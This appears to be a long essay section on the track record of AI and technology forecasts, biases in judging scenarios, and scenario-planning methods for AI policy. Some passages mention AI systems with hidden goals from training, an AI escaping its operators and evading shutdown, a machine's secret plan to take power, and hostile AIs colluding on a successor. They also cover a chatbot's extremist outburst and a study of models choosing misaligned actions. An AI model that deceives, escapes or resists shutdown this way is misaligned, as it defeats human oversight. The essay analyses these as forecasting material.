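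| Who judged the predictions for 2009 | Statements | Judged true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in one count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, in another count | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% |

The number of statements varies because the judges did not agree on what counted as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer split this in two and marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about intelligent roads earned half credit because local roads had stayed mostly conventional. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three claims depend on a fourth that turns out false, a judge who separates them records four failures instead of one.

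IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions difficult and contentious, and much of the difficulty comes from how people interpret ordinary words. Kurzweil seems to have called a technology "common" once people could buy it, while some of the volunteers scoring him looked for it in daily life. He also counted several processors in one machine as several computers. Some volunteers may not have known about recent products, which would have made their scores too low, and Kurzweil had an interest in a high score. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

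The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". The share of favourable ratings fell from 42% for forecasts ten years ahead to 24% for forecasts twenty years ahead. The longer horizon may not be the only reason, since the later predictions were also bolder.

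The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These described lifelike virtual presence, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch that many people would prefer to real contact. They gave their most favourable rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. One reader noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This pattern matters for merger, which needs changes in the body as well as better software. Kahn and Wiener's failed forecast about hibernation also fits the pattern, but a few extreme cases can't establish a general rule.

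Some of the false predictions may only have been early. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045. If he is consistently ten years too optimistic, that date becomes 2055, and if the world moves half as fast as he expected, it becomes 2085. Either delay would leave time for merger by 2100, but nobody has shown that his errors follow such a simple rule.

Two of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both came true briefly in many places in 2020 because of the pandemic, which he had not foreseen. The technology he forecast had existed for years, but contrary to his expectation, most people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

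### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onwards. Only 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about these dates. They found no sign that people tend to expect AI just before their own deaths, but "15 to 25 years from now" was the most common answer among both experts and non-experts.

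The evidence is too weak to support the common summary of this finding, that AI is always twenty years away. The most common answer may have come from only a minority of forecasters. The sample has about 15 predictions per decade, too few to show whether the typical predicted wait stayed the same throughout. It includes only people who chose to publish a date, and the researchers sometimes had to infer a single date from vague text.

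The dates experts predicted for human-level AI contradicted one another and looked much like those in predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts had little chance of becoming skilled at such forecasts. A prediction that resembles failed ones could still be correct. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, a forecast of "twenty years" would have been wrong in 1975 but right in 2015.

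In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 18 years ahead in 2024. The latest forecast falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found, but the size of the shift shows that the researchers changed their views and were not just repeating "twenty years". They may be overreacting to recent progress.

Forecasts of AI have also been too cautious. In 2020 Cotra modeled when companies would be able to afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. According to a later review by Alexander, quoted in a reader comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she expected better algorithms to make computing power go 30% further each year, and Alexander puts the true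 rate at 200%. Over five years, a given computer would become about 4 times as effective at her rate and about 240 times as effective at his.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task on which the easy gains had already happened. She had said she was least certain about this part of the model. Her forecasts for 2026 were also too low, so both of her known errors were in the opposite direction to Kurzweil's. Adding ten years to every AI prediction would have improved his dates and made hers worse.

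### Better evidence about long-range accuracy

Muehlhauser looked for stronger studies in his 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* He found that most old forecasts share the faults of Kahn and Wiener's list. The forecasts rarely include probabilities, are often ambiguous, and leave no way to tell how surprising a correct answer should be. He concluded that the historical evidence leaves it unclear how well or badly people can forecast decades ahead.

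Philip Tetlock and co-authors avoided some of these faults in a 2023 study of long-range forecasts in world politics. Participants had given probabilities for events up to 25 years ahead, on questions with reasonably clear answers, including whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can improve long-range forecasts, but only on some subjects.

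Tetlock's team deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and rarely. On such subjects, a forecaster can do well by learning how often change has happened and adjusting a little. Human displacement has no comparable history, so the study does not help a forecaster choose a base rate for it.

### Two detailed stories about AI

Before he led the work on *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI systems to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but they did so in 2022. He also expected an increase in AI-written propaganda, which did not happen.

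The story deserves credit because Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. But Alexander gives examples rather than a score, and he isn't an independent judge, since he later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. He also doesn't say how many other people wrote forecasts in 2021. If a thousand people had each told a different story, one would probably look impressive by now, and readers would be more likely to hear about that one.

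*AI 2027* contains more numbers. In February 2026 two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded 15 of its numerical predictions for 2025. For each one, they estimated the pace of real events as a percentage of the pace in the story, so 50% meant half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%, so a year of the story took roughly 18 months. The results were uneven, as the following selection shows.

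| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading American company's lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. Other results depended on which projection they were compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to stop that subject from dominating. A simple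 average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the rest of the story. The authors put its pace at 17%, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's starting point. Kokotajlo argues that the rate of improvement since then has been close to what they expected. Outsiders can't easily check this because the evidence conflicts. METR's trial with early-2025 tools found that programmers worked more slowly with AI, while Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, at the median, that AI doubled their coding speed.

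In August the two men and a colleague graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the story's pace and used 75% as a summary. This doesn't show that AI progress sped up between the two gradings, because the second left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They thought the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate. They judged its next chapter more of a miss, since China had apparently not centralized its AI projects under the state. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose as a test. They wondered whether they should have picked a different test.

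### Who checks the authors

People who grade their own forecasts can unintentionally choose favourable readings, as the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' suggests. Lifland and Kokotajlo limited that risk by publishing a spreadsheet of their numerical predictions and judgements, and they reported results that counted against them. Outside checks have been narrower. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) compared the story with events in July 2025 and found AI agents behind. Only three and a half months had passed, about 13% of the time until the story's AI systems were due to improve themselves without help.

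The predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* can be compared with other people's forecasts for the same year, a baseline that Kahn and Wiener's list lacks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of predictions for 2025, though the AI Futures Project was also involved in this work. On average, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best system reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about the benchmark, but its revenue forecast was more accurate.

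Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report, while human researchers directed the work and checked the facts. Complete independence may be hard to achieve when forecasters rely on the products they are forecasting.

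A pace below 100% is also not a failure if the authors expected it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and accepted that specific claims are more likely to be wrong than vague ones. Alexander describes the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

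In a reply to a sceptic's post, *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the story's authors agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027 as a median case. Both could therefore forecast 2027 well and still disagree about what happens next. As Epoch AI explains, two people may expect the same benchmark scores, but one thinks high scores mean human-level AI is near and the other thinks they mean little.

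### Capabilities, dates, adoption and control

These cases test forecasts of what machines can do, when they can do it and how widely people adopt them. They include a few political predictions, such as the one about chip exports, but none about who holds final authority once machines are more capable than people. Kahn and Wiener listed technical innovations, and Armstrong and Sotala studied dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known claims, of which Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems comes closest to the question of control. His argument gives no date, and it concerns machines more capable than any he could observe.

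The predictions in *AI 2027* that bear most closely on control have proved hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as some chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", but users had provoked some of the behaviour, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide how much it counted against their prediction. *AI 2027* also predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. Lifland and colleagues doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic meets that standard, since neither is yet secure against present AI agents. A reader of the first grading objected that the story's claims about alignment can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

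The accuracy of the early chapters of *AI 2027* can't show which of its two endings is more likely, because the endings share the same text up to the committee's vote in October 2027 and all the predictions graded so far come before that vote. Even if every one had been exactly right, the likelihood ratio between the endings would still be 1. Accurate early chapters are a reason to take the scenario's dates seriously, but a correct revenue forecast is no reason to favor the race ending, which nobody has tested yet.

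## Experiments on how people judge scenarios

Readers of the race ending of *AI 2027* may come to think that outcome more likely, even if the story taught them no new facts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly using scenarios about elections, sport and diplomatic crises. Their experiments suggest that people judge a future partly by how easily they can picture it and how well its parts fit together. Neither is a reliable guide to probability, because each added detail is one more thing that could turn out differently.

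### When the longer story seems more likely

In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe a test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome requires the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters gave it more than three times the probability.

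The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with 245 Canadian students who answered other questions. The figures are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete break in US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
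| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland. But someone who reads a single detailed scenario about AI is in the same position as the forecasters who saw the longer version, and has no shorter version for comparison.

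Tversky and Kahneman think the error arises because people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are. Suppose an invasion is 1% likely, and a break in relations is 40% likely if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.4%, but a forecaster who starts from 40% and adjusts downwards may stop too soon.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Adding a plausible motive has a similar effect. On average, students who were given "killed one of his employees" ranked it as less likely than other students ranked the same killing when the motive was to stop the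 employee from talking to the police.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked how many men out of 100, only about 25% did. People also recognise the rule when someone states it. In a question about rolls of a die, most people preferred to bet on a longer sequence that contained a shorter one, but 76% of a separate group picked the correct argument for the shorter sequence when they saw it written out.

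A forecaster can use the same trick. She might imagine 1,000 histories that begin today, count those in which machines take control by 2100, then count how many of those also include an engineered plague. The second number can't exceed the first. This keeps her answers consistent but doesn't help her estimate the first number.

### Imagining one future, and imagining many

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the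 team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Some students also had to explain the imagined event, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that the ease of imagining the event was enough to explain the effect, without any new beliefs about causes. The football result shows that the effect isn't automatic. Both experiments also used students who had little reason to care about accuracy.

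Working through scenarios inflated political experts' probabilities in an experiment that Philip Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The scenarios were about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had *unpacked* a general possibility into specific ones, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta approaching the United States, each of which seemed plausible while they were thinking about it.

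Tetlock uses "foxes" for experts who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, and "hedgehogs" for those who apply one big theory to everything. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in these exercises foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. They knew enough to fill in the details and were willing to take each possibility seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the stranger ones. LeCompte adds, in a review that shares the book's title, *Expert Political Judgment*, that more detail made the problem worse. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

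The exercises also appear to have made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, and two subjects are too few to show that unpacking usually does harm. Unpacking would have helped an expert who had overlooked a real danger.

Someone whose probabilities total 158% can divide each by 1.58, which lowers a 40% estimate to about 25%. The total is then 100%, but the proportions may still be wrong. Tetlock found a larger effect for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, so the scaled figures would still overstate the probability of change. With AI, people are likely to underestimate outcomes outside the three scenarios the most, because novelists and forecasters have written many vivid accounts of machines that serve, absorb or kill people, and far fewer of a plateau that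 lasts until 2100.

### The seven-step sum

Readers can resist a persuasive story by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a story has seven steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven happen is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Readers are therefore mistaken if they expect the ending just because they find every step probable.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can also mislead. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each put his overall chance at about 2%, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the figures were suspicious anyway, because a candidate who had cleared the first four hurdles would have been a strong favourite to clear the fifth. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the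 *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks people who break a prediction into stages often forget to update after each one, avoid very high probabilities, and overlook other ways to reach the same outcome.

Forgetting to update can cause a large error. In a hypothetical example, AI has an 80% chance of progressing quickly and a 20% chance of progressing slowly. Each of seven steps has a 95% chance of happening if progress is quick and a 20% chance if it is slow, which averages to 80% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). Multiplying the seven averages gives 21%, but the true chance that all seven steps happen is 56%, because they tend to happen together or not at all. Once the first step has happened, quick progress is more likely than before, and the chance of the second step rises to 91%.

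Small underestimates also accumulate. If each step is really 90% likely, the story has a 48% chance, more than double the original answer. The chance is also 48% if each step is 80% likely but has a fallback that works half the time. For example, a machine that fails to escape from one company's computers might escape from another's and reach the same ending by a different route.

Tversky and Kahneman also argued that scenarios tend to make a careful plan's success seem more probable than its failure, even when the two are equally probable. The plan succeeds only if many likely steps all happen, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Readers could overestimate the probability of *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending for this reason, because people keep control in it only if a series of measures works. But there aren't always more ways for people to lose control than to keep it. A machine's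 secret plan to take power also has many steps, and people could discover it at any of them. Forecasters therefore need to list the ways each ending could be reached or prevented before they multiply any probabilities.

### Trials of scenario planning

Scenario planning tests a decision against several contrasting futures and doesn't require people to say which future is most likely. Its defenders can therefore accept all of Tversky and Kahneman's experimental findings and still argue that scenarios help people choose well. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

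In 1993, the strategy specialist Paul Schoemaker published some of the first experiments on how scenarios affect judgment. In two of them, he asked students for ranges that they were confident would contain an uncertain figure. Students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges, which suggests that they had become less confident. Two more experiments tested whether the students' beliefs were consistent with one another. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, since the details that make an unfamiliar future seem more plausible also weaken people's confidence in the future they had expected. The experiments did not establish that the students' forecasts became more accurate, and wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that reading scenarios could make people more confident.

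Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested how scenario planning affects decisions. They gave 252 graduate management students a planning task and looked for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. Students who used scenario planning showed less of this bias. Their decisions also scored higher on quality than those of students who used traditional planning tools, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that the students rated their own decisions. A method that feels thorough could raise such ratings without improving the decisions.

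Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) were also dissatisfied that earlier trials had used only students, so they ran three field experiments in which experts judged real long-range investments. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes their workshops on transport infrastructure, which often lasts for decades. The companies and public agencies taking part intended to use the four scenarios in their own planning. Participants judged whether particular parts of the transport network should receive investment two to six days before a workshop, and again after working with a scenario, so the researchers could compare their answers.

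On average, the experts became neither more nor less confident. But Phadnis and colleagues found that they came to favour an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and to oppose it if it wasn't. Their choices also tended to become more flexible. That could be sensible when nobody knows which future will occur, because a flexible investment can be adapted later.

The link between scenario and opinion is also a reason for caution. If the organisers had chosen four futures in which railways were useful, all the participants might have come to favour railways. Likewise, officials who read only stories of displacement may come to favour different AI policies from officials who read only stories of obedient machines, although neither group has learned which outcome is more likely.

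None of these trials could show whether the experts chose well, since the value of a railway or port may not be clear for decades. Phadnis and colleagues also studied only one use of scenarios, while some organisations return to theirs for years. Forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy because their questions resolve sooner. In a two-year tournament on world politics, Tetlock and his colleagues taught some participants to generate more futures, and warned them against predicting too much change or letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. They taught others to start from base rates and average several estimates. The organisers listed the second kind of training when they reported what had made forecasts more accurate.

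Writing a scenario can still improve a plan, even if it doesn't improve anyone's probability estimates. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an example from the group's own work. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before machines became superhuman programmers. While writing the story, it realised that the two countries would lack the technology to check each other's compliance, so it added an urgent programme to develop it. This is an anecdote from people who write scenarios for a living, but readers can check the gap in the plan for themselves, which they can't do with a claim that the plan has a 40% chance of working.

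The group also warns that writers can become too confident in a story they have described in detail, or too attached to one path. Readers also can't tell which events the writers were sure about, because an event that the writers gave, say, a 38% chance either happens in the story or doesn't.

### Forecasts that change the future

Forecasts about AI can affect how companies and governments develop it. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their clearest example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components manufacturers could fit on a chip. Chipmakers then used it as a timetable for research and investment, because any company that fell behind expected to lose to its rivals. By 1996 Gordon Moore considered it more or less self-fulfilling.

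Moore's law was also useful because it helped many companies coordinate. Shared expectations about AI could also help governments prepare safety research and regulation in time. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes and then act on them together. If two governments each read that the other is about to build a decisive AI system, both may hurry, starting a race even if the original forecast was unsound.

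A warning can instead defeat itself. In a hypothetical case, displacement has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast prompts precautions that remove half a point of risk. A forecaster who publishes 30% cuts the real chance to 15%, half of what she forecast. If she publishes 20%, the precautions remove ten points and her forecast is exactly right. The more accurate forecast leaves people in greater danger, so a forecaster who cares most about accuracy would publish a lower number than a campaigner who cares most about safety.

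Stories about AI may also influence AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text that includes fiction and warnings about hostile AI. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in "Alignment Pretraining" (January 2026). They trained models from scratch on different mixtures of documents, then gave them situations with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on an ordinary mixture chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised that rate, while adding ones about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Further training as an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them.

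The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and they chose between described actions but could not carry them out. The researchers had to add many specially written documents to produce the effect, so one well-known scenario would probably make little difference. Still, the experiment gives some support to the worry that stories of displacement could make displacement more likely. Developers could respond by changing the mix of training text, so that authors could keep publishing warnings for people to read.

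## How scenario planners build a set of futures

Scenario planners write several contrasting futures so that no single story dominates a decision. Herman Kahn developed the practice at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, when he wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin because there were no records of one to study. Pierre Wack brought it into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Before the oil crisis of 1973, his team warned managers that exporting countries had good reasons to limit supply and raise prices. In a 1985 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Wack wrote that scenarios were little use if they only set out obvious uncertainties, such as a high or a low oil price. He wanted planners to separate what was already certain from what was still open. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will cause a flood downstream within days. Shell's success made the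 method famous, but it is weaker evidence that the method works than it seems, because one of several futures will often resemble what happens.

### Four ways to make a set

The simplest method uses two *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows. Planners choose two extremes for each and combine them in a grid of four futures. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, introduces its scenarios with two such uncertainties, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. A grid of four is easy to remember, but it leaves out every other difference between the futures. The Centre has five scenarios, so at least two must share a cell and differ in something the grid leaves out.

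*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. Planners list the possible states of each factor, form every combination and remove the incoherent ones. Ten factors with two states each give 1,024 combinations, so planners check pairs of states rather than whole combinations. If they decide that a worldwide ban on large AI models rules out the free release of such models, they can remove every combination that contains both, which is a quarter of the total.

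A third method is role-play, in which players create the scenario through their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies while a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described lessons from 43 games, including how races between teams made the game world less stable. The AI Futures Project used similar exercises for *AI 2027*. Players may react in ways a single author would not have imagined. But they face no real consequences, and the facilitator's beliefs about AI affect which moves succeed, so an outcome that occurs often in the game may still be unlikely in reality.

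*Backcasting* starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials three steps: describe the AI future they prefer, map the actions and policies that would have to come before it, and separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. The AI Futures Project found the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* in much the same way. In both cases, the route may be possible without being likely.

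### From 32 combinations to five

British officials built their first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) names five critical uncertainties: how capable AI will be, who will own and have access to it, how safe it will be, how much people will use it, and whether countries will cooperate.

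Each of the five uncertainties had two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The officials then tested all 40 pairs of extremes from different uncertainties. Rejecting a pair removed the eight combinations that contained it, unless an earlier rejection had already removed some of them. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

Nobody involved was trying to identify the most probable futures. The Government Office for Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, and wrote all five scenarios as if the UK government would introduce no new AI policy, an assumption it called implausible. Both choices suit officials who want to test a policy, because they need difficult problems and a world where the policy is not already in place. But anyone who treated the five scenarios as a fair sample of what might happen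 would be too pessimistic.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a rewritten set of scenarios. The office kept the five uncertainties, renamed most of them and added a sixth, labour displacement (lost jobs), because companies can use AI widely without replacing their workers. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale mark the limits of what the office thinks plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

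| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete and that people can afford the best systems. Security covers both whether AI systems act as intended and how much harm criminals or hostile states do with them. The scores summarise judgements and are not always consistent. Slow Burn, for example, has a 3 for access in its description but a 2 in an annex.

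In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall and job losses mostly affect junior staff. AI capabilities are equally modest in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both businesses and attackers. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators, gathers resources and evades shutdown.

AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, British firms automate quickly and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. So an official who knew only how capable AI would be in 2030 could not tell whether to prepare for a boom or a recession.

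In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. They also acquired hidden goals during training, and an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss the warning signs.

The office describes its middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, but the level may be lower than those trends imply. At this level, AI completes tasks that take a skilled person a month or longer. If METR's 16-hour time horizon from May 2026 doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of work, by the end of 2030. The office says it did not simply extrapolate METR's results. Those results come from software tasks that are tidier than most work, which is a good reason to expect less than the trend implies. Still, readers are likely to treat a level labelled "continued" as the default.

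To *stress-test* a policy, officials ask how it would fare in each scenario. Suppose they plan to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI by teaching them to manage AI systems. In Slow Burn, the programme would have few applicants. It would work well in Augmented Growth, where many jobs open up in overseeing and integrating AI. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, new jobs mostly call for manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so many graduates would remain unemployed. Adding courses in care work and skilled trades would make the programme useful in more of the scenarios. Officials can also add a *shock*, an unexpected event or failure, to a scenario. For example, government safety checks might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every possible use.

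### A larger grid

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis for its 2025 set. Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, each with a yes-or-no answer. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on advanced AI. The nine factors can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways.

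The researchers removed combinations of two or three answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. They explain several of these decisions, so readers can see what the set leaves out. For instance, they excluded worlds with no international agreement where one developer leads all others by at least a year but the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both could be true if it is Chinese, so the rule, read literally, also removes a future in which China is far ahead.

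The researchers also excluded worlds where powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those worlds were implausible. As with the first British set, the number of bad outcomes partly reflects what the researchers wanted officials to prepare for.

The two organisations also treat job losses differently. The Centre left them off its list of nine because it considers them largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The British office made them a separate uncertainty. This can be worthwhile, because equally capable machines lead to very different levels of unemployment in the office's two middle scenarios.

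Twenty outside experts commented on the Centre's drafts. The researchers had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts argued that rivals might settle into a long, tense standoff, so the researchers added a second ending to the Arms Race scenario. The Centre invited nobody with direct ties to the AI industry, while the reviewers of the 2026 British set included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

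Some people advised on more than one project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both the Centre's set and the British update, and the Centre also consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. In one of the Centre's endings, hostile AI systems with conflicting goals agree to build a joint successor, much as they do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Given the consultation, the idea's appearance in both should not count as two independent judgements.

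The research group Convergence Analysis has proposed a version of scenario planning for existential risk. In "Scenario planning for AI x-risk" (2024), Corin Katzke argues that the method suits the subject because forecasts about advanced AI are so uncertain. Researchers would define scenarios by factors such as how soon transformative AI arrives, then judge how well different strategies would reduce the risk in each. A single aim makes strategies easier to compare than in the British set, where a policy might raise growth but weaken security. It does not settle which strategy to choose when one works best if AI arrives soon and another if it arrives late.

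### Scenario scrutiny

Officials stress-test a policy by trying it against futures that somebody else has written. The AI Futures Project's method behind Plan A, *scenario scrutiny*, instead requires a policy's supporters to write the future themselves and say who does what, when and why.

The group's "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy" uses retraining as one example. If AI can do all office work, a scenario's author has to name the jobs people move into and say how long before AI can do those too. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario, governments launch retraining programmes and then realise that AI may automate many of the new jobs within a year. "Scenario Scrutiny" also uses the goal of beating China to AGI, where the author has to say what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up.

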